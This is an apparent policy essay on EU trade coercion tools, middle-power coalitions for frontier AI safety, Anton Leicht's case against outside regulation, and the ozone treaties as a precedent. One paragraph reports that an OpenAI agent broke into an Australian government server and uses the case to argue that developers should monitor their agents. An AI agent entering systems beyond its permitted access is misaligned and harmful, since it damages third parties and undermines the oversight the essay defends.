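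The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent in June, because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. Euronews' *В ЕС заявили, что не потерпят шантажа США* (2026) reported that a group of countries led by France supported using the instrument. The European Parliament also asked for it, but the Commission preferred to negotiate, and Trump later softened his threat. The instrument may have helped to deter him, but he had other reasons to avoid a break with his allies, so the case is weak evidence that it works as a deterrent. Two of the countries he threatened, Norway and Britain, are outside the EU, so the instrument would not have protected them.

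One obstacle is that the EU can recognise coercion only with the support of at least 15 of its 27 member states, representing 65 percent of its population. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the trade researcher Lukas Schaupp, examined 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly affected only seven states, and 12 states do not appear in the data. At least eight governments with little at stake would therefore have had to vote for a finding that could lead to a trade war.

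Schaupp proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has happened, while governments keep control of the response. The Commission would have to open a case when published indicators were met, so starting one would not depend on anyone's courage. He would also include compensation from the start. The Commission has promised a solidarity mechanism for states that suffer coercion or trade retaliation and planned to present it in December 2026.

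A second proposal, due on 9 December, would speed up responses further. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, announced an instrument for restricting access to the EU market, which may allow the Commission to act before it finishes an investigation. Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, citing Politico, reports that the Commission's measures now need the approval of a 15-state majority, and that France and Germany want them to go ahead unless such a majority blocks them. A hesitant government would then need 14 others to stop a response. Šefčovič says the instrument will apply to any country, although its main target is China.

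Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs to counter coercion, and that the question is whether its members can agree to use it. How much agreement they need depends partly on the voting rule. A coalition of five to ten states could adopt the Franco-German idea from the start. Compensation would begin once an agreed indicator showed that a member faced retaliation for enforcing the rules, unless most of the other members objected. Joint tariffs need more caution, because trade law may forbid them and states that have suffered no injury have a weaker right to respond.

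### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht raised an objection that goes further than the risk of defection, arguing in early 2026 that outside states cannot govern frontier development and that AI safety advocates who urge them to try are doing damage.

Leicht argues that a condition of sale in an important market is effectively a rule on development. If it makes a developer change how it builds a model, Washington will treat it as foreign control of an American industry. The developer can therefore ask its government for help whenever a requirement becomes a burden. Leicht accepts that the EU's code of practice is well designed, but he doubts that it adds enough transparency beyond California's law to justify the effort.

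Leicht thinks Europe's privacy law avoided this problem because officials and companies had built their routines around it before most politicians noticed. AI now gets attention from presidents, and so does any foreign rule on American technology. He expects that even a Democratic administration would not welcome more European regulation of American AI companies.

The attempt also has drawbacks. A state that confronts the United States over frontier safety uses up influence it might need for trade or defence, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. The confrontation also lets opponents in the United States dismiss safety rules as "European-style". And the advocates lose credibility with their own governments on problems those governments could act on.

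Leicht wants advocates to work on problems that an outside state can act on. It can fund defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, prepare for income moving from its workers to American companies, and reduce the chance that uneven access to AI leads to war. He adds that stronger outside states might one day influence frontier development again, but only if they look after their own interests first.

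### What has happened since

Leicht's doubts about enforcement have not been fully tested. The EU began using its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered its first questions. The powers have therefore had some effect, but answering questions demands little of a developer. The Commission has yet to use them to order a frontier developer to do anything burdensome, and Leicht expects it to back down at that point. The EU's retreat on foreign flights and the G7's on the minimum tax suggest he could be right.

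Advocates of a coalition accept part of his argument. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, where a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, and concluded that Canada needed partners. Another participant said that employees at leading American AI companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust their own government. Both speakers were anonymous, and the second remark was hearsay, so it is weak evidence of support inside the companies. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

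Public attention has helped both sides. In February, ECFR judged that most middle powers, including Japan and India, were uninterested in joint AI regulation. By September, the leaders of twenty countries were asking for control of frontier models, though Japan and India were not among them and their text was not binding. The next day Trump rejected a "globalist scheme", as Leicht had predicted. Leicht was probably right that outside states can no longer regulate American AI quietly, but they may now have enough support at home to do it openly.

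The Medicare break-in, in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government server, weakens Leicht's claim that frontier safety mainly benefits the rest of the world. It gave Australia its own reason to care how the company tested its models. Leicht could reply that better server security would have helped more than a dispute with Washington, and he may be right about that vulnerability. But Australia can't find and repair every vulnerability before an agent exploits it, and telling developers to monitor their agents would protect servers that haven't been fixed.

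Leicht calls on countries to concentrate on how they use AI, but Schwab and colleagues point out that most already do. The great majority of the provisions they found concern government purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks. This supports Leicht's view of what outside states can manage, but it also means that countries could add a few rules for developers without displacing that work. The researchers argue that the quickest improvement would be to attach consequences to tests governments already run, which each country can do without waiting for a treaty.

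Countries with little power over developers can also give evidence to those with more. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's suggestion that a country could keep a database of serious incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU's code, and share it with the EU AI Office. Kenya, for example, could then help enforce a rule without confronting an American company itself. It would carry much less of the burden, so it would have less reason to leave the coalition. However, Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-funded partner tends to set the agenda.

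Leicht's warnings about US politics and the limited supply of experts have been answered less fully. The Democrats' victory in November may make American safety laws more likely, but it does not show that Americans would welcome foreign ones. An expert who spends a year designing a coalition also cannot work on cyber defence during that time. The case for using experts on a coalition is strongest where the same work also helps cyber defence, such as incident reporting and the testing of AI agents.

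### Does it take a crisis?

A 2026 Chatham House paper, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, suggests that the coalition's advocates may be too early. It argues that meaningful global coordination cannot happen while private companies hold the data on what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions have no enforcement power. Coordination would become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments had existing institutions to build on.

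The incidents of 2026 crossed borders but did little visible harm to the public, and governments responded mostly with declarations. An October comment from Chatham House described the Call for Control as a possible sign that middle powers were building the networks they need. Britain promised at the UN General Assembly to lead on a global AI agreement, and it will chair the G20 in 2027.

A worse incident would make a coalition harder to break up, but it would not stop free riding. Suppose a disaster raised the value of enforcement in the five-state example from 10 to 100. A home government would then have to offer a member of the minimum coalition more than 98, rather than 8, to leave. But if all five states were enforcing, each could still save 2 by leaving enforcement to the others, so the coalition would still need thresholds and benefits reserved for members.

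The ozone treaties show the value of having a framework for negotiation in place before a crisis. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits on CFCs but provided for further agreements and regular meetings. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Negotiators could build on the convention, and they finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The Antarctic discovery added to the pressure for an agreement, but it was not their only reason, since scientists had not yet settled the cause of the loss.

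Governments could prepare for an AI disaster in the same way, by adopting the evidence-sharing and emergency powers that joint enforcement needs anyway. These steps cost much less than excluding a developer, so they should be easier to agree on before a disaster. They would also shorten the time after a disaster when a frightened government has to choose between doing nothing and banning every frontier model at once.
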